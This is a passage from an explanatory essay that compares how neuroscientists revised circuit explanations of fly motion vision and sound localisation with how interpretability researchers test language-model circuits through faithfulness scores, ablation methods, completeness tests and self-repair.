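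The choice of stimulus can also hide half of the mechanism. When Haag and colleagues used bars 180 degrees wide, T4 cells hardly responded to a single flash, so there was almost no response to suppress and they saw only enhancement. With bars 4.5 degrees wide, they saw suppression as well. A year earlier, another laboratory had concluded that T4 cells use enhancement alone. Haag and colleagues argue that this laboratory's method, flashing two positions simultaneously, could not distinguish between the possible mechanisms. In *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017) then found both mechanisms in all four subtypes of T4 and T5 cells, which prefer upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion.

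Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2018) recorded voltage inside T4 cells and concluded instead that suppression was enough, since fast excitation and slower, offset inhibition could account for the cells' responses to moving stimuli. The other group had measured calcium, which does not always rise in proportion to voltage, so its signal can show amplification that is absent from the voltage.

Meanwhile, connectomes were revealing more inputs to the T4 cell. An early wiring diagram had identified two main types, Mi1 and Tm3, and some researchers took them to be the two arms of a Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. More complete reconstructions added Mi9 at one end of the T4 cell's branches and Mi4 and C3 at the other. Mi1 and Tm3 both connect in the middle, so in the later account they jointly provide the direct signal.

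*A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* notes that biologists knew where the computation happens, which neurons feed it, which transmitters those neurons use and where on the cell they connect. Biologists still did not know how a single neuron could multiply its inputs.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) found an answer in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* by recording voltage from T4 cells and all five of these input types. Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in the T4 cell. These channels hold the cell's voltage near its resting level, so excitation has little effect. When light reaches Mi9's part of the visual field, Mi9 becomes inactive, the channels close and the same excitation changes the voltage more.

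Some round numbers show why this resembles multiplication. Suppose excitation pulls the voltage towards 50 millivolts above rest, while inhibition and the cell's ordinary leak both pull it back to rest. The voltage then settles at this level above rest:

50 × excitation / (excitation + inhibition + leak)

With excitation at 1, inhibition at 2 and leak at 1, the voltage rises by 12.5 millivolts. If the inhibition stops, it rises by 25 millivolts. Stopping the inhibition without any excitation has no effect, so excitation and the loss of inhibition together raise the voltage by more than the sum of their separate effects.

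Groschner and colleagues' model predicts that the T4 cell's electrical resistance should rise just before the cell responds to motion in its preferred direction. They measured the resistance and found that it peaked at about 147% of its starting value. They also removed the glutamate-gated channel from T4 cells, which broadened the cells' tuning. The altered cells gave 90% of their full response to edges moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction, compared with 73% for normal cells. Flies without the channel in T4 and T5 cells turned too far in response to moving bright edges but not dark ones. When flies could control the position of a dark bar, normal flies tended to keep it in front of them, while the altered flies performed at chance.

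These experiments support the model much more strongly than a good fit to T4's output would have, because the model also predicted what happens inside the cell and what happens without the channel. They also change the meaning of "enhancement", since the channel mainly reduced responses to other directions and did not boost the response to the preferred one. The model is still incomplete because it omits two wide-field cell types that supply about 15% of the inputs to the T4 cell's branches.

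The Barlow–Levick model's central idea, inhibition, still holds in the mammalian retina, but anatomists have found that the inhibition is more elaborate than a delayed copy of a neighbour's signal. It comes from starburst amacrine cells, whose individual branches already respond best to motion in one direction. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) mapped these connections in a mouse and found that the branches mostly contact output cells that prefer the opposite direction. The inhibitory cells therefore already do part of the direction detection that Barlow and Levick's circuit assigns to a single comparison.

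Researchers distinguished the fly models by recording from T4, the cell where direction selectivity first appears. They compared its response to a sequence of flashes with the sum of its responses to each flash alone. Nobody had the tools to record from T4 when the models were new, but the ambiguity could have been found without recordings, because the two circuits produce the same outputs in the table above.

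### Where is the sound?

A sound from the right reaches the right ear before the left. In humans the difference is at most about two-thirds of a millisecond, but people use it to locate sounds. In *A Place Theory of Sound Localization* (1948), the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how the brain might do this. In his model, nerve fibres from the two ears run to a row of neurons, each of which fires most when signals from both ears arrive simultaneously. The fibres differ in length, so each neuron fires most for a different time difference between the ears.

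For example, suppose a sound reaches the right ear 0.3 milliseconds before the left. The neuron that fires most is the one whose signal from the right ear takes 0.3 milliseconds longer to arrive than its signal from the left. Its place in the row therefore indicates where the sound came from. Jeffress had no recordings of such a circuit, but his proposal was specific enough for anatomists to look for it.

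Barn owls can catch mice in the dark by sound. Carr and Konishi (1990) traced and recorded from the fibres that carry timing signals to the nucleus laminaris, a part of the owl's brainstem. Fibres from the two ears enter the nucleus from opposite sides, and the delay in each set grows steadily as the fibres cross it. The neurons between them respond most strongly when signals from both ears arrive at the same time. This arrangement closely matches Jeffress's drawing, and textbooks presented his model as the way brains locate sounds.

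Recordings from mammals gave different results. Jeffress's model suggests that the neurons' preferred time differences should cover the range that the animal's head can produce. McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer (2001) recorded from the midbrain of guinea pigs and found that the preferred difference depended on the pitch a neuron was tuned to, and was often around an eighth of a sound wave's cycle. At 250 hertz a cycle lasts 4 milliseconds, so an eighth is 0.5 milliseconds, which is more than a natural sound can produce between a guinea pig's ears.

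The neuron can still help locate a sound. Its tuning is broad, and a small movement of the source changes its firing most when the sound is near the middle. In this account, the brain compares the overall activity of two broadly tuned groups of neurons, one on each side, and no single neuron represents a location.

Brand, Behrend and colleagues (2002) then questioned the source of the delay. They recorded from neurons in the medial superior olive of gerbils, the brainstem region where mammals first compare the timing of sounds at the two ears. When they blocked inhibition there with a drug, the neurons' preferred time difference moved to about zero. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition shifts the tuning away from zero, an effect Jeffress had attributed to the length of the fibres.

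Delay lines can still be defended in part, because the owl's circuit is real and the findings in gerbils don't change that. Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated that the best way to represent time differences depends on head size and the pitch of the sound. By their analysis, an owl does well with neurons tuned to time differences across the whole range, while a small mammal listening to low sounds does better with two broadly tuned groups. Delay lines may exist in mammals too. Smith, Joris and Yin (1993) traced fibres in cats and found that those from the opposite ear grow longer along the medial superior olive, as expected of a delay line, although fibres from the ear on the same side showed no matching pattern.

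The case for inhibition is also disputed. Franken, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded voltage inside gerbil neurons while the animals heard sounds, and the results fitted none of the existing models. They proposed that the delay arises partly within the neuron that detects the coincidence, because its recent input changes how it responds to the next signal. The evidence against Jeffress's model as a general account of how mammals locate sounds is fairly strong, but researchers agree much less on what should replace it.

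Physiologists would have found the limits of the owl result sooner if they had also recorded from a second kind of animal. They had reason to try this, since birds and mammals evolved their eardrums separately and locate sounds at different pitches. At each pitch, they needed to measure the full spread of time differences between the ears that neurons preferred, because every model was consistent with some neurons detecting coincidences.

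### How the explanations changed

In all three histories, the parts that researchers first identified matter. LE neurons excite the gill's motor neurons, fly neurons both enhance and suppress signals, and barn owls have delay lines. Later work added parts, such as the slug's interneurons and the fly's Mi9 cells. It also revised the account of how the parts operate, showing that a fly neuron multiplies by losing inhibition. Finally, it narrowed the conditions or animals that an explanation covers. The direct synapse matters more for a firm tap than for a light touch, and Jeffress's circuit fits owls better than gerbils.

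The evidence for these revisions came from measuring the total input, recording inside the cell that performs the operation, and moving to a different stimulus or species. Further proof that the original parts were involved would not have revealed what was missing. In animals, those measurements came decades after the circuits were proposed, but in a language model a researcher can make equivalent ones as soon as someone proposes a circuit, starting with how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces alone.

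## Running the circuit alone: what faithfulness scores measure

The usual first test of a circuit is to run it alone, as Wang and colleagues did to get their faithfulness score of 87%. A researcher chooses inputs that elicit the behaviour, ablates everything outside the circuit, and compares the result with the intact model's.

Wang and colleagues built their inputs from 15 sentence templates. To get replacement values, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names and averaged each head's output. They could not average over the IOI sentences because each one repeats a name. The average would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is part of what the circuit does. They averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

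They then replaced every head's output with its average, except at the heads and positions in the circuit. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 (13%) lower than the full model's 3.56.

### Setting the zero point

The 87% is a plain ratio of the circuit's score to the model's. Newer papers usually subtract a baseline first, as in this formula from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026):

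faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is an average over the inputs, and "empty" is the score with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's average score equals the model's, and 0 means the circuit scores the same on average as an empty circuit.

The baseline matters most when random guessing scores well. Suppose a model picks an athlete's sport from three options with 90% accuracy, and a circuit does so with 33% accuracy. The plain ratio is 37%, but the formula gives the circuit 0 because its accuracy is no better than chance. The correction should be small for the logit difference, because a fully ablated model will probably give both names similar logits.

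The score exceeds 1 if the parts outside the circuit were, on balance, suppressing the answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Circuits can score low even on the kind of data used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 59 scores measured on such data, for circuits found by a fast approximate search. Seventeen were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative.

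### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when designing an ablation:

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to cut | A part's whole output, one connection, or a path from input to output | Whole output |
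| Replacement value | Zero, average, value from another input, random noise | Average |
| Word positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a normal run |
| Set to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven published methods, and no two made the same six choices.

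Noising means putting corrupted activity into a normal run, and denoising means putting normal activity into a corrupted run. A researcher can test a circuit by noising everything outside it or by denoising the circuit itself, and a good circuit should produce the behaviour either way. But a denoised head sends its normal output to every later part of the model, including parts outside the circuit, which may pass the information on. If the researcher instead noises every connection outside the circuit, information about the original input can travel only through the circuit.

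Miller and colleagues then scored the IOI circuit again under different choices. Cutting connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Using replacement values from another input instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating without regard to word position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median score well over 100%.

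Smaller details also affected the score. When John was the giver, the circuit scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John". It also scored higher when the replacement averages came from more sentences than the roughly seven per template that Wang and colleagues had used.

The same problem affected a circuit in a small four-layer model that fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation (its docstring). When Miller and colleagues cut connections, the circuit did much better if they replaced the missing values with averages than with values from another input, so how much its discoverers trusted it might have depended on which replacement they tried.

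Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit by cutting connections if its discoverers defined it as a set of connections, and testing it at particular positions if they specified positions. The replacement value is harder to choose because it changes what the circuit has to do.

### Three replacement values, three tasks

Imagine a head outside the circuit that contributes two things to the residual stream: a constant signal that the next word is a name, and a variable signal for which name. Each kind of ablation treats them differently:

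- **Zero ablation** removes both signals. The circuit has to work out that a name comes next and then choose the right one.
- **Mean ablation** keeps the constant signal and removes the variable one. The circuit only has to choose the name.
- **Resample ablation**, which uses the head's output on another input, keeps the constant signal and adds one for a name from the other sentence. The circuit has to choose the right name despite misleading information.

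A circuit can therefore pass under mean ablation while omitting the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include that mechanism. In their tests on a tiny model compiled from a known program, the correct circuit depended on the type of ablation. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation preserves it, so the circuit can omit the connection.

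The ablation method also changes the empty baseline. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated a whole model on the sports task, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 0% when they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values pointed to the wrong sport.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablating part of a model can harm its performance. Deletion removes the information the part was carrying, and only this effect measures what the part contributed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value supplies false information, so that later parts process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

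To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the part's output is always a

Loss here means how far the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's. To find the constant that minimizes this loss, Li and Janson start from the part's average output and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement draws from a set of constants, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the set. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing.

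For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation, and more under zero and resample ablation.

The choice of ablation also affects how well the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand scores. Under the older ablations, an algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss, which makes the original look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson argue that this favours optimal ablation, since Wang and colleagues found their circuit by carefully studying the mechanism.

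However, fitting the constant to the task makes the test easier to pass. The constant can supply anything useful that is the same for every sentence, such as the signal that a name comes next. In the virtual fly with a worm's connectome, a trained decoder compensated for the wrong nervous system. A constant can compensate far less because it cannot respond to the input. Still, a high score under optimal ablation shows only what the circuit can do when the rest of the network is replaced with the best possible constant.

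### Silencing a brain area

Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches as a warning about ablation. Those experiments followed a puzzling result in rats, reported in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then injected part of the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. All five rats had severe trouble with the task, which would normally count as good evidence that the motor cortex belongs to the circuit for this skill.

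But rats with permanent damage to the motor cortex could still perform the task when tested five to ten days later. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

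Otchy and colleagues looked for the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. One brain area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is essential for song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the finches' songs broke down into something like a young bird's babbling. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds' songs were almost normal as soon as they resumed singing two days later.

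To see what happened in between, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed most of Nif in four. In those four, HVC's background activity dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours. Its activity during song also changed at first but returned to its earlier pattern within days. The song was back to normal by the second day. Evidently, HVC could produce the song without Nif's signals once it had time to adjust.

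*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that a skill may also survive a lesion because a different area has taken over. That is less likely here, because the songs returned in their original form without practice, and HVC's old activity pattern returned with them.

An ablated language model is always like the finch just after the injection, because its weights are fixed and its later parts never adjust to the missing input. Optimal ablation partly substitutes for recovery by adjusting the replacement value to suit the later parts.

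A faithfulness test ablates most of the model at once, which can have large side effects on the score. The score falls if the ablation introduces false signals that disrupt the circuit, but rises if it removes parts that suppressed the answer, as seems to have happened when the IOI circuit outperformed the full model on sentences that repeat both names. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is missing parts, and a circuit that is missing parts can still score near 100% if the ablation also removes parts that suppressed the answer and the two effects cancel out.

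### Averages can hide every error

The same balancing can happen across prompts. Suppose we test a circuit on two prompts and get these logit differences:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

If we average first and then divide, the circuit scores 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%. If we divide first and then average, it scores 187.5%. The circuit is wrong by 1 on both prompts, so its mean absolute error is 1, which would show the mismatch that is not visible in the 100% score.

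Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the model's. When Miller and colleagues instead divided for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially. Scores for some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Averaging first avoids these extreme values, but it can also make a circuit look faithful when it is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts and concluded that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

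### The worst cases

A circuit can score well on average even if it is missing a part that matters only occasionally. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token and is zero if they are identical. If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and 8.83 would mean about 1 in 7,000.

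They tested the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used resample ablation, so each test needed an original input and a second one to supply the replacement values. In matched pairs, the two IOI sentences shared the same place and object and differed only in the names. In mixed pairs, the place and object could differ too. For each circuit they ran a million pairs of each kind:

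| Circuit | Average, matched | Worst, matched | Average, mixed | Worst, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |

The mixed pairs are a harsh test, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend them by arguing that nothing in the proposed IOI algorithm depends on the place or the object. If the algorithm is a complete explanation, changing the place or the object should not hurt the circuit's performance. In the worst mixed pair, the sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

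The matched pairs are closer to the original tests of these circuits, so failures on them are harder to dismiss. The IOI circuit usually did well, with a divergence below 2.49 for 99% of pairs, but its worst result was more than 15 standard deviations from the average. In one bad case, the prompt said that Stephen and Jacob were at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model predicted "Stephen", while the circuit's output strongly favored "Jacob". The sentence that supplied the replacement values also contained the name "Jacob", so spoofing may explain part of this failure.

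Many of the worst IOI sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit explanation is incomplete, but they have not identified any such parts. Basketballs also featured in four of the ten worst mixed pairs, so romance cannot explain all the poor results.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer matched the model's. These pairs combined a starting year late in the century, such as 1694, with replacement values from a sentence about a year ending in 01. A large divergence was predictable because few years are valid answers to the original sentence, while nearly all are valid answers to the replacement sentence.

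Sampling can bound how often a circuit fails badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,736 independent samples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a level that the divergence stays under for at least 99% of inputs. This does not bound the divergence on the remaining 1%.

### Comparing circuits with chance

Even a precise faithfulness score doesn't show how good a score has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

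- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** after ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's performance should bear no statistical relation to the original's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled models with known circuits, and both passed all three. The other four all failed the equivalence test. Two of those four came from small models. The circuit for induction (continuing repeated text) passed the other two tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits, which come from GPT-2 small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections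 and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. The circuit in the two-prompt example would pass the equivalence test because it does better than the model on one prompt and worse on the other. A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test fails to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

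They also compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, a random circuit of that size is still likely to omit something vital. If a task needs 20 particular connections and each has a 90% chance of being included, all 20 will be present only about 12% of the time. The comparison shows that the researchers found important connections, but it provides little evidence that they found all of them.

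When Shi and colleagues ablated the circuits instead, the result depended on the replacement values. For IOI and greater-than, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the values came from a similar input with key words changed, but not when they were set to zero. One possible reason is that a fully replaced model behaves as though it had received the other input, while a partly replaced one has to combine conflicting signals.

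### What researchers report now

Many papers from 2026 use the normalised formula, though they apply it differently. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which studies refusal and flattery, uses a corrupted run as the baseline. It counts a circuit as faithful if the circuit recovers at least 85% of the difference between the corrupted and normal runs, and it does not cap scores at 100%.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses mean ablation to test MLP neurons that help with arithmetic. Its baseline ablates every attention head and MLP neuron, but its circuit run leaves all the heads and the first 16 layers of MLP neurons untouched. The chosen neurons' score therefore includes whatever those parts contribute, so even an empty set of neurons could score above zero.

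Other papers compare whole probability distributions. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) uses this score:

faithfulness = 1 − KL(circuit) / KL(empty)

KL divergence is never negative, so the score cannot exceed 1 and errors on different prompts cannot cancel. The score also depends on the probability of every possible next token, so a circuit that gives "them" too high a probability scores lower even if it ranks "Mary" above "John". Khadka trained a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small while keeping this score high. Because such a program might learn to raise the score without finding a better circuit, Khadka also compared its circuits with published ones and with random circuits of the same size.

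*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also uses KL divergence. It compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100. But researchers have not settled on a single measure. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) scores its circuits by how often the correct objects are among the top predictions, because several answers can be right and their order doesn't matter.

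A faithfulness score also depends on how large the researcher allows the circuit to be. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), citing Mueller and colleagues (2025), says that researchers usually measure faithfulness at several sizes and summarise the resulting curve in one of two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so a circuit scores higher if it outperforms the model. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so outperforming the model counts as an error. The distance is better for judging an explanation, because a circuit that outperforms the model isn't behaving like it.

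*Slaying the Hydra* also adds a removal test, which measures the damage from ablating the circuit itself.

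## Removing the circuit: backup parts and redundancy

A faithfulness test cannot reveal a second mechanism outside the circuit, because the researcher ablates that mechanism before measuring anything. In the earlier example of a model with two identical paths, the researcher can expose the second path by removing the first and leaving everything else running.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found something similar in the IOI circuit, where most classes contained several heads. To check that they had not missed a name mover, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that now acted directly on the answer. They added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers.

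In the intact model, these heads vary more than spare copies of the name movers would. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends mostly to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured how much the backups add directly to the logit difference. The backups already added 0.57 in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the name movers were ablated. The model's total logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

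### The subset test

Wang and colleagues designed the subset test to catch such omissions. If K is the set of heads removed from both the circuit and the model, the test compares the average logit differences that remain:

incompleteness for K = | circuit without K − model without K |

A complete circuit has a small gap for every possible K.

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. The gaps were small when K was a random set of heads (they tried ten) or a whole class of heads. They then built ten more sets with a greedy search, which picked one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap from these sets was 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference (the match with the circuit's faithfulness score is a coincidence), so the circuit is incomplete by their own standard. The greedy sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left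 the reason for the large gaps to future work.

The test did distinguish this circuit from a worse one. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit scored better on faithfulness. Removing random sets of parts or whole classes of them quickly showed that it was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

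Testing every subset K of a circuit takes too long. At one second per subset, testing all 67 million subsets of the IOI circuit would take about two years, and each extra head would double the time. A circuit of 200 neurons has more than 10^60 subsets.

Under this formula, deleting a part can also, oddly, turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, as Niels and Iván describe in a LessWrong post. Suppose a model adds the outputs of three parts. Part A does the task perfectly, and the other two always output +1 and −1, so they cancel. A circuit made of A and the +1 part gets the task wrong because nothing cancels the +1, so it counts as incomplete. Deleting the +1 part leaves A alone, which counts as complete.

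This happens because K can be the empty set, in which case the gap is the difference between the circuit and the model with nothing removed. An unfaithful circuit therefore always counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra part. The example assumes zero ablation. Under mean ablation the missing −1 part would keep its constant output, and the problem would disappear. Researchers could also avoid most of the confusion by reporting the faithfulness gap separately from the gaps for other choices of K.

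### The removal test

The removal test needs only one choice of K, the whole circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* puts it on the same scale as faithfulness:

removal score = (model without circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

The ideal score is 0. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons for matching verbs to their subjects was close to perfect on both this score and faithfulness.

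Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also prefer the removal test, since a small sample of subsets may be unreliable. But a toy circuit in their paper can be used to show how the two tests disagree. It has four input parts, A1 to A4, which we can say output 1 normally and 0 when ablated. They feed three gates:

- **B1 is an AND gate.** It outputs 1 only if A1 and A2 are both on.
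- **B2 is an OR gate.** It outputs 1 if A3 or A4 is on, or both are.
- **C is an ADDER gate.** It outputs B1 + B2, which is 2 in the intact model.

Here is how three candidate circuits do, if each also includes the gates and we ablate only the inputs:

| Inputs in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without those inputs | Largest gap in the subset test |
|---|---|---|---|
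| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with A1, A3 and A4 passes the removal test perfectly, although it omits A2. Ablating A1 is enough to disable the AND gate, so also listing the gate's other input would not improve the result. This circuit fails the subset test before anything is removed, because it outputs 1 and the model outputs 2. If both tests use the same measure, any circuit that passes the subset test also passes the removal test, because the subset test covers every K, including the whole circuit.

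The removal test is therefore weak by itself. In a long chain of necessary steps, any single step would pass it. Also requiring the circuit to be faithful solves this problem for the toy circuit, but not for every circuit. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever at least two of three heads are on. A circuit with two of the heads is perfectly faithful, and removing both from the model destroys the behaviour, yet the circuit omits the third head. The omission shows up only when we remove just one of the listed heads, because the circuit then fails while the model still works.

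### Noising and denoising find different gates

The toy circuit also shows why common search methods miss backups. Most of them use noising (corrupting parts of a normal run) and not denoising (restoring parts of a corrupted run). If we change one part at a time and treat corrupted parts as outputting 0, the results are:

| Part changed | Noising, starting from 2 | Denoising, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
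| A1 or A2 (inputs to AND) | Falls to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| A3 or A4 (inputs to OR) | Stays at 2 | Rises to 1 |
| B1 or B2 (inputs to ADDER) | Falls to 1 | Rises to 1 |

Noising misses the inputs to an OR gate because when one input is corrupted, the other still activates the gate. Denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate because restoring only one of them doesn't activate it. Chen and colleagues therefore run both methods and classify each connection by which method finds it. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

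Some search methods miss part or all of an OR gate with inputs A3 and A4. If a greedy search corrupts A3 first, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves A3 corrupted. Corrupting A4 then lowers the output, so the search keeps A4. If it had started with A4, it would have kept A3. A gradient method finds neither, because it estimates the effect of each connection while all the others work normally.

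Chen and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small with a greedy method, a gradient method and a method that learns which connections to keep. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun ("themselves" after "Many girls insulted"). For circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found by combining noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gradient method improved most, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, while those found by denoising alone were less faithful. Repeated searches with the combined method also returned circuits that were more similar to each other.

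To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same part of the IOI circuit. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one.

The gates were also consistent with what the heads do. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both previous-token and duplicate-token heads. An OR gate nearly always took its inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

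The labels are less certain than the toy circuit suggests. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ADDER connections are labelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues matched the two circuits in size and assumed that this aligned them. The share of each gate type also depended heavily on the search method. The greedy method found roughly equal numbers of all three types, while the learned method found far more ADDER connections. Changing one part at a time can also miss a mechanism under both noising and denoising. In the model that needs two of three heads, corrupting one head has no effect, and neither does restoring one.

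### Self-repair

Backup behaviour occurs in many models, and researchers usually call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer.

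After an ablation, a later attention layer often added more to the logit of the leading answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

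Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit with how far that logit fell after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

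Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup parts. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by roughly its own size before the transformer converts it into logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the other parts contribute 10 to a logit and the ablated head contributed 0.5. If the stream shrinks by 2%, the 10 becomes about 10.2, restoring 0.2 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

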